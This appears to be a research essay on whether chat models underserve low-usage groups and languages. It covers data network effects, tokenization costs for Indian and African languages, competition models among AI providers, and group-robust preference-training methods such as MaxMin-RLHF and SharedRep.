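User data can turn an early lead into a lasting one. *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) distinguishes two ways this happens. In across-user learning, a company pools its customers' data to improve the product for all of them, which attracts more customers and therefore more data. In within-user learning, the product improves for each person through their own use, so switching to a rival means starting again. Both kinds of learning favour groups that use the product heavily.

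Neither kind of learning guarantees dominance. In the policy article *Data-enabled learning*, Hagiu and Wright argue that the effects of such learning are usually weaker than ordinary network effects, in which a product becomes more useful simply because others use it. They also think data locks customers in less than network effects do. Much depends on how soon additional data stops helping.

*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that measured this directly, run in April 2020 with Cliqz, a small German search engine. The experiment used 5,000 queries drawn from five bands of popularity. Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and produced results using twelve amounts of its stored data on past searches and clicks, from 0.1% to all of it. Human assessors rated a sample of the results without knowing which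 search engine had produced them.

For popular queries, the search engine Cliqz's result quality levelled off once it used about 20% of its data, and its results were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, quality was much lower and was still rising when Cliqz used all its data. People made the queries in the two rarest bands only about once a week on average, but these queries accounted for 74% of searches. Google's results were only slightly worse for rare queries than for popular ones.

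This was a strong test of whether data matters, because only the amount of data changed. It did not show whether Cliqz could have matched Google with more data, and the company announced its closure soon afterwards. Klein and colleagues also cite an experiment in China in which a smaller search engine removed the market leader's data from the version some users saw. Clicks on its search suggestions fell by 4.6%.

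A question in a low-usage language resembles a rare search query, since few earlier users have asked anything like it. But almost everyone makes rare searches, so a search company has a strong commercial reason to handle them well. It has less reason to work on questions that only a small group asks. Chat models may also generalize from one question to another more readily than a system that relies on past clicks.

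Klein and colleagues describe a model by Prüfer and Schottmüller in which a data advantage discourages innovation. The firm with more user data can improve its product at lower cost and can quickly copy a smaller rival's improvements. Investors foresee this and don't fund the rival, so the leader has little reason to innovate either. Klein and colleagues recommend making large search engines share their data. Hagiu and Wright warn that such rules can unintentionally leave customers worse off. Sharing may also do little for a low-usage group, because even the largest provider may have little data from that group to share.

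### Whether fewer providers means fewer versions

More users do not necessarily bring many more providers. Berry and Waldfogel note in *Product Quality and Market Size* that when quality comes from fixed costs, a market can stay concentrated as it grows, because leading firms spend more on quality. In the late 1990s, the Chicago area had about 53 times as many people as the Fargo area but only about five times as many daily papers, after adjusting for their unequal circulations. Chicago's papers were longer and had far more reporters.

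A single owner would remove some duplication. In the example with 1,000 majority and 500 minority customers, a company that owned every product would offer the majority two products instead of four, because a third would add only 63 customers at a cost of 100. It would still offer the minority one product. The gap in variety would narrow, but only because the majority had fewer products to choose from.

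Competition can lead to customization that a single provider would not build. Suppose that two providers each serve half of the group of one million in the $2 million example, and that each user also brings in $4 of other profit. If one provider customizes its chatbot and attracts all 500,000 of its rival's users, it gains $2 million from them and $0.75 million in revenue from the customization, which together cover the cost. A provider that already served the whole group would gain only the $0.75 million and would not build it. However, a provider may not customize if it expects its rival to copy the customization and win back the users it lost. The two providers would then have spent $4 million to create a benefit of $3 million.

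More providers also split the data. In the earlier example of a language with 50 reactions, five equal providers would have ten reactions each, and the standard error would rise from 5.7 to 12.6 percentage points. For the language with 10,000 reactions, it would rise only from 0.4 to 0.9. A small group may therefore do best with one provider that specializes in it, rather than several that each have a small part of its data.

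### Languages that cost more to serve

Some groups also cost more per user to serve. Chat models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the cost of running a model rises with the number of tokens. The tokenizer, the program that divides the text, uses a fixed vocabulary that usually comes from mostly English text, so it tends to split other languages into more tokens. Businesses that buy access to a model pay for each token, so they bear the extra cost. When users pay a flat subscription, the provider bears it.

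In *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) counted tokens in 2,009 sentences professionally translated into Indian languages. The table shows how many tokens each language needed per English token. Sarvam AI builds models specifically for Indian languages.

| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o and later OpenAI models | Sarvam 30B and 105B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
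| Bengali | 5.90 | 1.72 | 1.21 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 |

OpenAI's newer tokenizer removed most of the extra cost for Hindi and Bengali but none of it for Santali. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) found that Bengali programming questions needed 1.56 times as many tokens as English ones with GPT-4o's tokenizer, but 4.5 times as many with the widely used tokenizers of Qwen2.5 and Mistral. More tokens also slow down answers and leave less room for earlier conversation. Even with GPT-4o's tokenizer, a model that can read 128,000 tokens at once can read only as much Bengali as would take 82,000 tokens in English.

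African languages have a similar range. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) reports that with GPT-5's tokenizer, the median African language needs 1.88 times as many tokens per word as English, and Amharic needs 7.4 times as many. With Google's Gemma 4, Amharic needs 2.5 times as many. Somide treats these ratios as differences in cost, but they compare tokens per word rather than tokens for the same text. Amharic often expresses in one word what English expresses in several, so the difference in cost is probably smaller.

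Arimbur and colleagues estimated the cost of a customer-service chatbot that handles 100,000 conversations a month, at November 2026 prices. With GPT-4o, it would cost about $600 in English, $940 in Hindi and $3,000 in Odia. With Sarvam's 105B model, it would cost about $55 in Odia, less than a tenth of the cost of GPT-4o in English. The choice of model can affect cost more than the choice of language, although these estimates don't account for answer quality.

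A larger group makes fixed costs easier to cover, but not serving costs. Suppose that the customized chatbot in the $2 million example brings in $0.75 per user and costs $0.30 per user to run in English. The provider then needs 4.4 million users to break even. At the Hindi ratio for OpenAI's newer tokenizer, running costs rise to $0.47 per user and the provider needs 7.2 million users. At the Odia ratio, they rise to $1.50, so the provider loses money on every user and cannot break even at any group size, even though each member values the customization at $3.

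Companies can lower these running costs by spending more up front. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes ways to add tokens to a finished model with limited loss of quality. This work is a fixed cost, so it is easiest to justify for languages with many paying users.

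## The case for following usage and relying on competition

Supporters of following usage consider people's own behaviour the best available evidence of what serves them, and they expect providers that compete for customers to act on it. High fixed costs do not rule this out, because both the cost of adapting a model and the reward for doing so can change.

### Why usage might be a fair guide

Han and colleagues trust users' reactions more than the judgements of annotators who follow guidelines, because an annotator cannot know whether an answer solved the problem that led someone to ask. To check that heart reactions reflect more than a passing mood, the researchers compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether those users were still active in their second week. After adjusting for first-day usage, they found that users whose rate of hearts was 10 percentage points higher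 had 8% higher odds of staying. A similar difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and a similar difference in thumbs-down went with 7% lower odds.

Heart reactions reflect only part of what people want, though. Users of Meta's assistant left them mostly on friendly chat, recommendations and personal writing, often to end a conversation warmly. They rarely left them on refusals, even justified ones.

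Weighting by use also gives the most influence to the people the model affects most often. In the opening example, the 2,000 people send 100,000 messages a month. If the model always answers briefly, 65,000 of its answers are the length their readers prefer. If it always answers at length, the option that would win a poll of all 2,000 people, only 35,000 are.

This calculation treats every answer as equally important, although a quiet member might use the chatbot only for medical questions while a busy one asks for jokes. It also treats the number of messages as fixed, but people may send few because the answers suit them badly. If long answers led each quiet member to send more than about 48 messages a month, while busy members kept sending 90, long answers would please readers more often in total than brief ones do now.

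### Cheaper personalization and growing markets

Memory and in-context personalization weaken the argument from fixed costs. Once a provider has built a memory feature, it can serve another group with the same software and model. *FleetPilot* (2026), which describes one personalization method, notes that adding a user's history to the context requires no training and takes effect immediately. If each user has separate weights, every change of preference requires another round of training and deployment. In the earlier example of a group of one million, a provider could profit from customization if its existing memory feature brought the cost below $0.75 million.

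Running costs remain because the history takes up tokens, and OpenAI's tokenizers use far more tokens for Odia than for English. *Supervised Fine-Tuning vs. In-Context Learning* (2026) models how users respond when they pay for the computation needed for personalization. As the price rises, they supply fewer examples and move from fine-tuning to the cheaper in-context method, and above some price they stop personalizing. Where users pay by the token, Odia speakers would reach that point sooner than English speakers.

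Providers also have a reason to serve new markets if they want to grow, and India is the best-documented case. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) presents a test of 2,278 questions about Indian culture and everyday life, written in 12 languages by 261 experts from across the country. OpenAI started with India partly because about a billion people there do not use English as their primary language, and partly because India is ChatGPT's second-largest market. Business Standard's *India is shaping how OpenAI builds products, says CTO Vijaye Raji* (2026) reported that the company was adding Hindi voices and exploring a distinct version of its products for India, where the number of ChatGPT users had doubled in a year. A month later, according to Rediff's *OpenAI Launches In-Country AI Processing For Indian Businesses* (2026), OpenAI began processing Indian businesses' requests in India.

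Anthropic (2026) announced that it had been curating better training data in ten of India's most widely spoken languages for six months. India is its chatbot's second-largest market, and the company's annualized revenue there had doubled since October 2025.

Both companies invested in languages that their models handled less well than English, which supports the argument from growth. But they began with languages that have tens of millions of speakers. Raji told Business Standard that OpenAI would extend its voice features to the most widely used Indian languages first, at a pace that depends on available training data. Odia is in OpenAI's test but not among Anthropic's ten languages, and Santali is in neither. The prospect of growth also led the companies to look for information that usage had not supplied, which they got from recruited experts and curated or licensed data.

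### A model of competition among providers

In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask whether competition can serve every user even when no provider shares any user's goals. For example, a drug manufacturer that offers doctors an AI system for diagnosis has a reason to steer them towards its own products.

In their game, each provider first commits to a policy, a rule for what its model writes at every point in a conversation. Each user then picks a provider, decides what to ask, and takes an action such as prescribing a drug. User *i*'s payoff U_i(a_i, y) depends on her action a_i and on the true state of the world *y*. The providers have information about *y* that she lacks. Provider *j*'s payoff V_j(a_1, …, a_n, y) depends on *y* and on what all *n* users do. All payoffs lie between 0 and 1. A provider can write a separate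 policy for each user in the personalized game but must offer everyone the same policy in the anonymous game. An equilibrium is a set of policies in which no provider can gain by changing only its own.

The Weak Market Alignment condition has two parts:

V_j(a_1, …, a_n, y) ≈ Σ_i λ_ji F_ji(a_i, y) + c_j

U_i(a_i, y) ≈ Σ_j w_ji F_ji(a_i, y) + c_i

F_ji measures how much provider *j* likes what user *i* does, and λ_ji measures how much that user matters to the provider. The weights λ_ji and w_ji cannot be negative, and c_j and c_i are constants. The first line means a provider's interests can be split user by user, to within an error ε_P. The second means each user's interests are a mixture of what different providers want from her, to within an error ε_U. A provider that counts towards a user's mixture must also give that user some weight.

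Suppose one provider gains only when a doctor prescribes drug A to a patient it suits, and another gains only when she prescribes drug B to a patient it suits. Neither gains from every correct prescription, but their gains add up to 1 whenever she chooses correctly, so together they satisfy the condition.

Collina and colleagues compare each user's payoff with a benchmark. This is the most she could get from a provider that fully shared her goals but used only the information common to all the providers that meet the condition. In the personalized game, every user in every equilibrium gets at least

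benchmark_i − 2ε_U − 2ε_P Σ_j (w_ji / λ_ji)

For a proof by contradiction, suppose a user gets less than this. Any provider could offer her the benchmark policy, and she would switch to it. Nothing would change for anyone else, because each user sees only the policies written for her. Since her payoff is a mixture of the F terms, a large enough rise in it must raise at least one provider's F term by more than the errors could offset. That provider would gain by making the offer, so the original policies were not an equilibrium.

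When ε_P is zero, the weights λ_ji drop out of the formula, so a user who matters very little to the providers has the same guarantee as one who matters a great deal. This is the most favourable result for small groups. But even a small ε_P can make the guarantee useless for a user with a low weight. If a user's interests match those of a single provider, with w at 1 and ε_P at 0.01, the last term is 0.04 when λ is 0.5. When λ is 0.02, the term is 1, which is the whole range of payoffs.

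The game also assumes that writing a policy costs nothing. If it had a cost, the provider in the proof would make the offer only if its gain from that one user or group exceeded that cost, so the size of the group would matter again. The case for competition therefore depends on personalization being cheap.

### When everyone gets the same policy

Collina and colleagues prove that the anonymous game can fail all its users under the same weak condition. Their proof has two providers that know the answer to a question and two users who do not. Suppose there are 100 possible answers. A user gets 1 for acting on the right answer and 0.05 for declining to act, so declining is better than guessing. Provider 1 gets 0.25 if user 1 is right and 0.75 if user 2 declines. Provider 2's payoffs are the reverse.

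If both providers reveal nothing, both users decline and each provider gets 0.75. Without personalization, a provider that revealed the answer would reveal it to both users and get 0.25. Neither provider has a reason to reveal it, so each user gets 0.05 instead of the 1 she could have had. With personalization, provider 1 can raise its payoff from 0.75 to 1 by privately informing user 1, and provider 2 can do the same with user 2. When both do this, both users learn the answer and each provider gets 0.25, less than the 0.75 it got when both revealed nothing.

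The example shows that anonymous competition can fail, but full disclosure is also an equilibrium. If both providers already reveal the answer, neither can hide it by going silent.

To restore a guarantee without personalization, Collina and colleagues use a Strong Market Alignment condition:

V_j(a_1, …, a_n, y) ≈ Σ_i λ_ji U_i(a_i, y) + c_j

Each provider must now want a weighted mixture of what the users want, to within an error ε, and every user must get some weight from at least one provider. If one policy, such as revealing everything, is best for all users, each user i gets at least her benchmark minus 2ε/λ*_i, where λ*_i is the largest weight any provider gives her.

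If no such policy exists, a provider can ask users in its first message who they are and then follow the best policy for each. Users have no reason to lie, but the question takes one round of conversation. The possible loss to a user includes the value of that round multiplied by the ratio of everyone else's weight to her own, so it is larger for users in smaller groups. For a user with 1% of the total weight, the ratio is 99, so a round worth only 0.01 could add 0.99 to her loss.

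New users can also undo the anonymous guarantee. In one example, a provider tells its only user the truth, and her payoff is 1. A second user then arrives, and the provider would rather this user declined. It therefore stops informing either user, and each gets two-thirds. In the personalized game, existing users keep their guarantees when new users arrive.

Competition can also lead providers to converge on the majority's favourite. Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Market Games for Generative Models*, study platforms that each choose one model for all their users. Let ρ be the smallest lead that the majority's favourite model has over any rival among majority users. Let Γ be the largest difference, in either direction, between that model and any rival among other users. It is an equilibrium for every platform to choose the majority's favourite if the majority's share of users is at least

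1 − 1 / (1 + 2Γ/ρ)

When Γ equals ρ, the threshold is two-thirds. If revenue followed messages, the busy community's 90% share would reach it even if Γ were 4.5 times as large as ρ. More choice does not always help users either. In another example, two platforms serve different groups with different models, and the average user's payoff is 0.85. When a third model becomes available, both platforms adopt it and the average falls to 0.84.

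### A test with survey answers

Collina and colleagues tested their conditions on OpinionQA, a dataset of US survey questions and demographic groups' answers to them. The groups stood in for users, language models for providers, and survey questions for states of the world. A group's payoff from an answer was the share of its members who chose it, and a model's payoff was the probability it assigned to that answer. The researchers then measured how closely a mixture of models could reproduce each group's answers.

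Mixtures of models fitted better than the best single model. Each added model improved the fit, though by less than the one before. Some groups were consistently harder to fit, with errors 5–20% above the average for their category. These groups were not always small or poor. Very conservative respondents were the hardest political group to fit in both surveys. The hardest religious group was Protestants in 2017 and agnostics in 2021, and the hardest income group in 2021 was people earning $100,000 or more. Mormon and Jewish respondents depended heavily on a few particular models, so they would have more to lose if one of those models left the market.

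Errors under the strong condition were about 40% larger, or 30–40% in the detailed results, although the two fits predict different quantities. Poor coverage was a bigger obstacle. The anonymous guarantee multiplies the error by 2/λ*_i. With a single model, 1/λ*_i for the worst-covered group ranged from about 7 to more than 10,000, and even at 7, an error of 0.05 would allow a loss of 0.7. Adding one or two models reduced 1/λ*_i by orders of magnitude for political groups, but for religious groups it levelled off only with four or five models.

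The test supports the idea that different models can cover different groups' opinions, but the models were not competing for users. Collina and colleagues measured average errors, whereas their theorems depend on the worst case. They also gave every demographic group the same weight in each model's payoff, so the test does not address the main worry for a low-usage group, which is that a provider would give it much less weight.

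### Whether users find the best provider

The guarantee also depends on users choosing whichever provider serves them best. People do move between chatbots. ChatGPT's share of visits to generative AI websites fell from about 76% in June 2025 to 53% in May 2026, while Gemini's rose from under 9% to about 27%, according to Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026*. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) found that 82% of 170 active users had used at least two chatbots in the previous six months.

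Awan and colleagues' respondents came mostly from online technology communities, and four-fifths used chatbots daily, so they were unusually well placed to compare them. Even so, those who had started with ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than those who had come to it from a competitor. The researchers attribute the gap to habit and defaults, but it may also arise because people who disliked their first chatbot stopped using it. PYMNTS's *The First Chatbot Consumers Try May Be the One They Stick With* reports that most consumers encounter conversational AI through a single dominant platform.

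In the game, each user sees what every provider would do for her before she chooses. Real users mostly learn this by trying a product. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,999 US users and concluded that trust in an assistant comes more from using it than from its reputation. Someone who sends ten messages a month has few chances to try a rival.

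Personalization adds to this difficulty, because switching means starting again with an assistant that has no memory of the user. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that this helps leading firms, and that giving users a right to take their history to another provider would weaken the effect. The argument is theoretical, and the paper does not measure the size of the effect, but it implies that personalization, on which the guarantee depends, can also make users less likely to leave.

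An earlier paper on the same approach, *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025), derives guarantees for a user with bounded rationality, who does not always choose the best option. It considers only one user, so it does not cover a market in which some groups choose worse than others.

### How much a provider must know about each user

The proof for the personalized game relies on a provider offering a user the policy that is best for her. To do so, the provider has to know what she wants, and a low-usage group has supplied little of that information. Asking users who they are does not solve the problem, because the provider still needs a suitable policy for each answer they might give.

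Defenders of personalization can reply that the user's own context may be enough. For example, a member of the quiet community can tell the chatbot to write longer answers, and that one sentence replaces hundreds of reactions. This works when people know what to ask for and the model can already do it. Remembering that a user prefers long answers in Santali helps little if the model writes Santali badly.

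A short history can reveal much about preferences that people don't state. *P-GenRM* (2026) describes a reward model that infers a person's criteria from past choices between pairs of responses. Its accuracy was 60% with one pair per person, 65% with two and 73% with three, and a fourth pair did not improve it. On a different test, *PersonaFactor* (2026) also found rapid gains from the first few items of history and little from later ones. *MoF* (2026), however, reports its best results on one task with about 128 recent interactions, which a busy member would supply in six weeks and a quiet member in 13 months.

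How quickly a method adapts to a user also depends on the kind of evidence it uses. At one heart per thousand messages, a quiet member would leave one about every eight years, so methods that depend on explicit reactions would almost never adapt to her. Methods that learn from her messages could start adapting within weeks.

Several methods that work with very little history from a new user first learn from other users. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) describes one that builds a stock of common patterns from earlier users and uses a newcomer's history to select among them. With one past record, it reached 81% accuracy on a news-classification test, and the paper attributes much of the personalization to the shared patterns. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes a similar method, which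 outperformed rival methods with a single example from each new user.

Data from other users sometimes helps only a little. In *P-GenRM*, adding typical profiles drawn from other users raised accuracy by only about two points, from 72.7% to 74.3% on one dataset and from 65.3% to 67.5% on another. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025) gave a chatbot examples from similar people in a database of 10,000 simulated users, and the gain over using each person's own unrelated history was also small. One to five relevant examples from a user's own history improved the chatbot's answers, but so did wrongly labelled examples, because all the examples came from stronger models than the chatbot. Part of the improvement therefore had nothing to do with personal taste.

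These experiments test adaptation to new individuals more than to new communities. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) divides the participants in each of two datasets into "seen" and "unseen" halves, so the unseen users come from the same pool as the people the model learned from. If the quiet community's preferences differ from every pattern the model has learned, a few examples can only select the closest pattern, which will still be wrong.

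*Beyond Retrieval* (2026) recommends relying on what the model has learned from everyone until a newcomer has enough reliable interactions, because updating a personal profile from one or two examples can be unstable. For a newcomer with no history, its method uses the shared model. If the threshold were 30 messages, a busy member would pass it in ten days and a quiet member in three months.

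## The case for changing how the algorithm weighs groups

Engineers can change how much each judgement counts, so usage volume does not have to determine a group's influence. In the opening example, if engineers count each of the quiet community's judgements nine times in the training loss, support for brevity falls from 65% to 45%, which matches a poll of all 2,000 people.

Reweighting groups by size helps only if size is the problem. A group's preferences may be harder to learn, or the group may have supplied too little data for the extra weight to help. Researchers have therefore designed methods that train for the worst-served group, draw on larger groups' data, or keep the groups' rewards separate.

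### Training for the worst-served group

Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF alongside their impossibility result. It follows the egalitarian rule from social choice theory, under which a society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible. Training looks for the chat model π that achieves

max_π min_u { E[r_u(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) }

Here r_u is the reward model for group *u*, E is the average over prompts *x* and the model's responses *y*, and the KL term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model π_ref.

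If nobody knows who belongs to which group, engineers can find the groups with expectation-maximization, a standard technique for sorting unlabelled data into clusters. They choose the number of clusters and start with one reward model for each. They assign each person to the cluster whose reward model best predicts that person's choices, retrain each reward model on its cluster's choices, and repeat until the assignments settle. At each step of training the chat model, they then find which cluster's reward model gives the current responses the lowest average score, and adjust the chat model to raise that score.

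In a small test with film reviews, 80% of the preference data favoured positive text and 20% favoured short text. Training on a single reward model produced positive but wordy reviews, while MaxMin produced reviews that were both positive and short. A larger test used Tulu 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 simulated the annotators, who came from three pairs of groups with different preferences. Expectation-maximization sorted all the simulated users into their groups correctly after four rounds.

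The table shows the results as one group in each pair grew to outnumber the other. Reward accuracy, shown for one pair, is the share of a group's choices that the reward model predicted correctly. The win rate, averaged over the three pairs, is how often GPT-4 chose the trained chat model's answer over the original model's when judging by a group's preferences.

| Training | Reward accuracy, majority | Reward accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
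|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model, 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Single reward model, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| Single reward model, 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Single reward model, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| MaxMin | – | – | 56.6% | 57.2% |

Most of the minority's loss in reward accuracy had already occurred at a ratio of 2:1. MaxMin has the highest win rate for both groups, but Chakraborty and colleagues report only one MaxMin result for each pair, apparently with groups of equal size. The fair comparison is with the 1:1 row, where MaxMin's gains are 4.3 points for one group and 1.4 for the other. With only 50 test prompts, chance could produce differences that small.

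Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply a similar idea to DPO, so they need no reward models. They add the group's name to the prompt and solve

min_π max_α Σ α_g L_g(π)

L_g is the DPO loss on group *g*'s comparisons, and the weights α_g are non-negative and sum to 1. The maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss, so solving the formula minimizes the worst group's loss.

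Group Robust Preference Optimization shifts the weights gradually. At each step, it draws a comparison at random and multiplies the weight of that comparison's group by e^(η × loss × N/N_g), where η is a step size, N is the total number of comparisons and N_g is the number from that group. It rescales the weights to add up to 1, then updates the chat model by an amount proportional to the group's new weight times N/N_g. In the opening example, N/N_g is 1.1 for the busy community and 10 for the quiet one, which cancels the ninefold difference in usage, so the weights α_g depend on how badly the model fits each group.

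In simulations with 300 comparisons from two groups, this method gave the worst-served group a lower loss than ordinary DPO or reweighting by size did. Its lead over reweighting was smaller when the groups differed only in size. Ramesh and colleagues say it offers no significant advantage when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn.

They also tested the robust version on real opinions from GlobalOpinionQA, which records how many people in each country chose each answer to survey questions. Using answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, they trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, to favour each country's most popular answer over another picked at random. Over five runs, the robust version improved accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap in loss between the best-served and worst-served countries.

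The two countries that the model served worst were already behind before preference training. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, these were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data, with 712 questions, compared with 309 for China. The worst-served group is therefore not always the one with the least data, so training that prioritizes the worst-served group will not necessarily help a low-usage group.

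### How to tell which group is worst served

Shirali and colleagues object that comparisons reveal only differences between a group's scores, so engineers have to choose a convention for the overall level of each community's scores. The convention makes a large difference to MaxMin in the opening example, where the busy community's choices put the brief answer 0.85 points ahead of the long one and the quiet community's choices put it 1.39 points behind. The table shows how often the MaxMin model would write briefly under three conventions, with β at 1 and no initial leaning.

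| Convention | Community that limits the result | Brief answers |
|---|---|---|
| Each community's two scores average zero | Both equally | 50% |
| The long answer scores zero for both | Quiet | 20% |
| The brief answer scores zero for both | Busy | 70% |

The second and third conventions give one community exactly the model it would have chosen for itself. All three fit the data equally well.

Group Robust Preference Optimization avoids this problem because it compares prediction losses, which adding a constant to a group's scores does not change. But a group can have a high loss only because its members disagree. Suppose the group name in the prompt lets the model fit both communities perfectly. The busy community would still have a loss of 0.61 and the quiet one 0.50, because a 70–30 split is harder to predict than an 80–20 one. The algorithm would keep moving weight to the busy community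 even though no model could predict its choices better.

### Learning what groups have in common

MaxMin trains a separate reward model for each group, and in the opening example the quiet community's model would have only 100 opinions a month to learn from. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, propose learning some of what the reward models need from everyone's data. They write group *u*'s reward weights as

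θ_u = B w_u

The matrix B describes K traits of a response, such as brevity or correctness, and the K numbers in w_u describe how much group *u* values each trait. In the opening example, the model would learn to recognize the traits from all 1,000 opinions, and would need the quiet community's 100 only to learn how much that community values each trait. The chat model is then trained for the worst-served group, as in MaxMin.

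Their theory overstates the benefit of sharing. Its upper limit on every group's error shrinks as the whole dataset grows, however little data the group itself supplies. This cannot be right as stated, because a group with no judgements could have any values in w_u. Sharing reduces how much data a small group has to supply, but the group still has to supply some.

Mukherjee and colleagues compared the methods on film reviews, varying the minority's share. The majority wanted short text, while the minority's score gave 70% of the weight to positive sentiment and 30% to brevity. The table shows the average score of the finished chat model's responses. A model trained on the groups' true scores reached 0.808 for the minority and 0.848 for the majority.

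| Minority share | Minority, MaxMin | Minority, SharedRep | Majority, MaxMin | Majority, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.445 | 0.693 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.567 | 0.670 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.592 | 0.767 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.523 | 0.750 |

When the minority's share was 1%, its score was about 16% higher with SharedRep than with MaxMin. As the share fell from 20% to 1%, the minority's score fell by 12.3% with MaxMin and by 5.2% with SharedRep. The paper gives 5.53% for SharedRep because it divides by the lower score. The experiment was designed so that both groups valued brevity, which suits a method that looks for shared traits.

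The results were less consistent on school mathematics problems, where the majority wanted brief solutions and the minority wanted step-by-step questioning. SharedRep's minority score was higher than MaxMin's when the minority's share of the data was 1%, 5% or 10%, but lower at 15% and 20%. MaxMin's minority score also fell from 0.239 to 0.137 as that share rose from 1% to 5%, and SharedRep's fell from 0.310 to 0.270 as it rose from 1% to 20%. Extra data from a group should not make a model serve it worse, so some of these differences probably reflect chance variation between training runs.

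Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, apply the idea of shared structure to individuals. In one version, each person has an ideal point in a space of possible responses, and a response scores higher the closer it is to that point. PAL assumes that every ideal point is a weighted average of K prototypes:

a_i = w_i1 p_1 + … + w_iK p_K

The weights for person *i* are non-negative and add up to 1. Everyone's data help determine the prototypes and how the model measures distance. For a new user, engineers keep both fixed and learn only the K weights. With two prototypes, they need to learn only one number, because the second weight is 1 minus the first.

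For a simplified version of the model, Chen and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse predictions for a new user can be than if that user's preferences were fully known. One part of the limit shrinks in proportion to √(K/m), where *m* is the number of comparisons the new user supplies. The other part is small only when the number of earlier users is large compared with D², where D is how many numbers describe each response. A few comparisons from a new user can therefore be enough if many earlier users have already supplied a lot of them.

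PAL was tested on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, relabelled so that most users preferred longer summaries and a minority preferred shorter ones. Given ten comparisons from each new user, PAL predicted 91.6% of their choices. The personalized system of Li and colleagues predicted 55.3%, though it predicted 91.0% for users it had trained on. This test favours PAL, because the other system treats all new users alike and does not learn from their ten comparisons.

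The preferences in this test were also easy to learn because they differed in only one way. Even so, a quiet member who gives one opinion per hundred messages would take more than eight years to supply ten comparisons. The product could avoid this delay by asking each newcomer ten questions at the start.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL cannot represent someone whose tastes lie outside the range of its prototypes. If the prototypes correspond to answers of 100 and 300 words, every weighted average lies between them, and a person who wants 500 words gets 300 at most. This limit matters most for a community that supplied little of the data used to learn the prototypes. Chen and colleagues suggest adding prototypes as new kinds of users arrive, but those users have to supply the data for them.

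### Keeping groups' rewards separate

A simpler approach is to cluster people and train a separate reward model for each cluster, without looking for shared traits. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) applies a version called Preference-Aware RLHF to 971 comparisons made by 60 simulated annotators. A third of the annotators preferred concise responses, a third detailed ones and a third technical ones. The method represents each annotator by the average content and length of the responses they preferred, sorts annotators into three clusters, and trains a small reward model on each cluster's comparisons.

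| Cluster | Accuracy, one reward model | Accuracy, separate reward models |
|---|---|---|
| "Majority" | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| First "minority" | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Second "minority" | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| Overall | 46.9% | 67.9% |

The gap between the best- and worst-served clusters fell from 15.9 points to 9.6. However, the simulated groups were equal in size, so the experiment shows the effect of mixing conflicting preferences, not of being outnumbered. The single reward model's overall accuracy was also below the 50% expected from guessing, so it was a weak baseline. Gopinadh and colleagues did not go on to train a chat model.

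Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, keep one chat model but measure its progress separately for each cluster of users. They modify Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common training algorithm in which "group" refers to several responses to the same prompt, not to people. The standard algorithm compares each response's reward R with the average for its batch:

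advantage = (R − batch average) / batch standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The personalized version, from researchers at Apple, calculates the advantage using the average and standard deviation of all rewards so far for the user's cluster.

For example, suppose responses for one cluster have averaged 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and three responses to a new prompt score 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50. The standard algorithm discourages the first because it is the worst of the three. The personalized version gives the three responses advantages of 1, 1.5 and 2 and encourages them all, because each scores above the cluster's average.

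Wang and colleagues illustrate the need for their personalized version of the algorithm with three clusters whose responses succeed 90%, 10% and 50% of the time. The standard algorithm gives these clusters average signals of 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0, so the 50% cluster has the most influence on training. But under the paper's formulas, the personalized version produces the same three numbers, because each cluster's long-run average and spread in this example equal those of its batches. The two methods differ only when results vary from prompt to prompt. The personalized version also doesn't change the number of examples from each cluster, so a cluster with nine times the usage of another still supplies nine times as many updates.

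The main test used the film histories of about 6,000 people, sorted into ten clusters by age, sex and occupation. The model had to pick which of four films each person watched next.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best and worst clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Group Relative Policy Optimization | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| Variational Preference Learning | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| Personalized version, 1 cluster | 73.0% | 10.1 points |
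| Personalized version, 10 clusters | 75.7% | 11.3 points |
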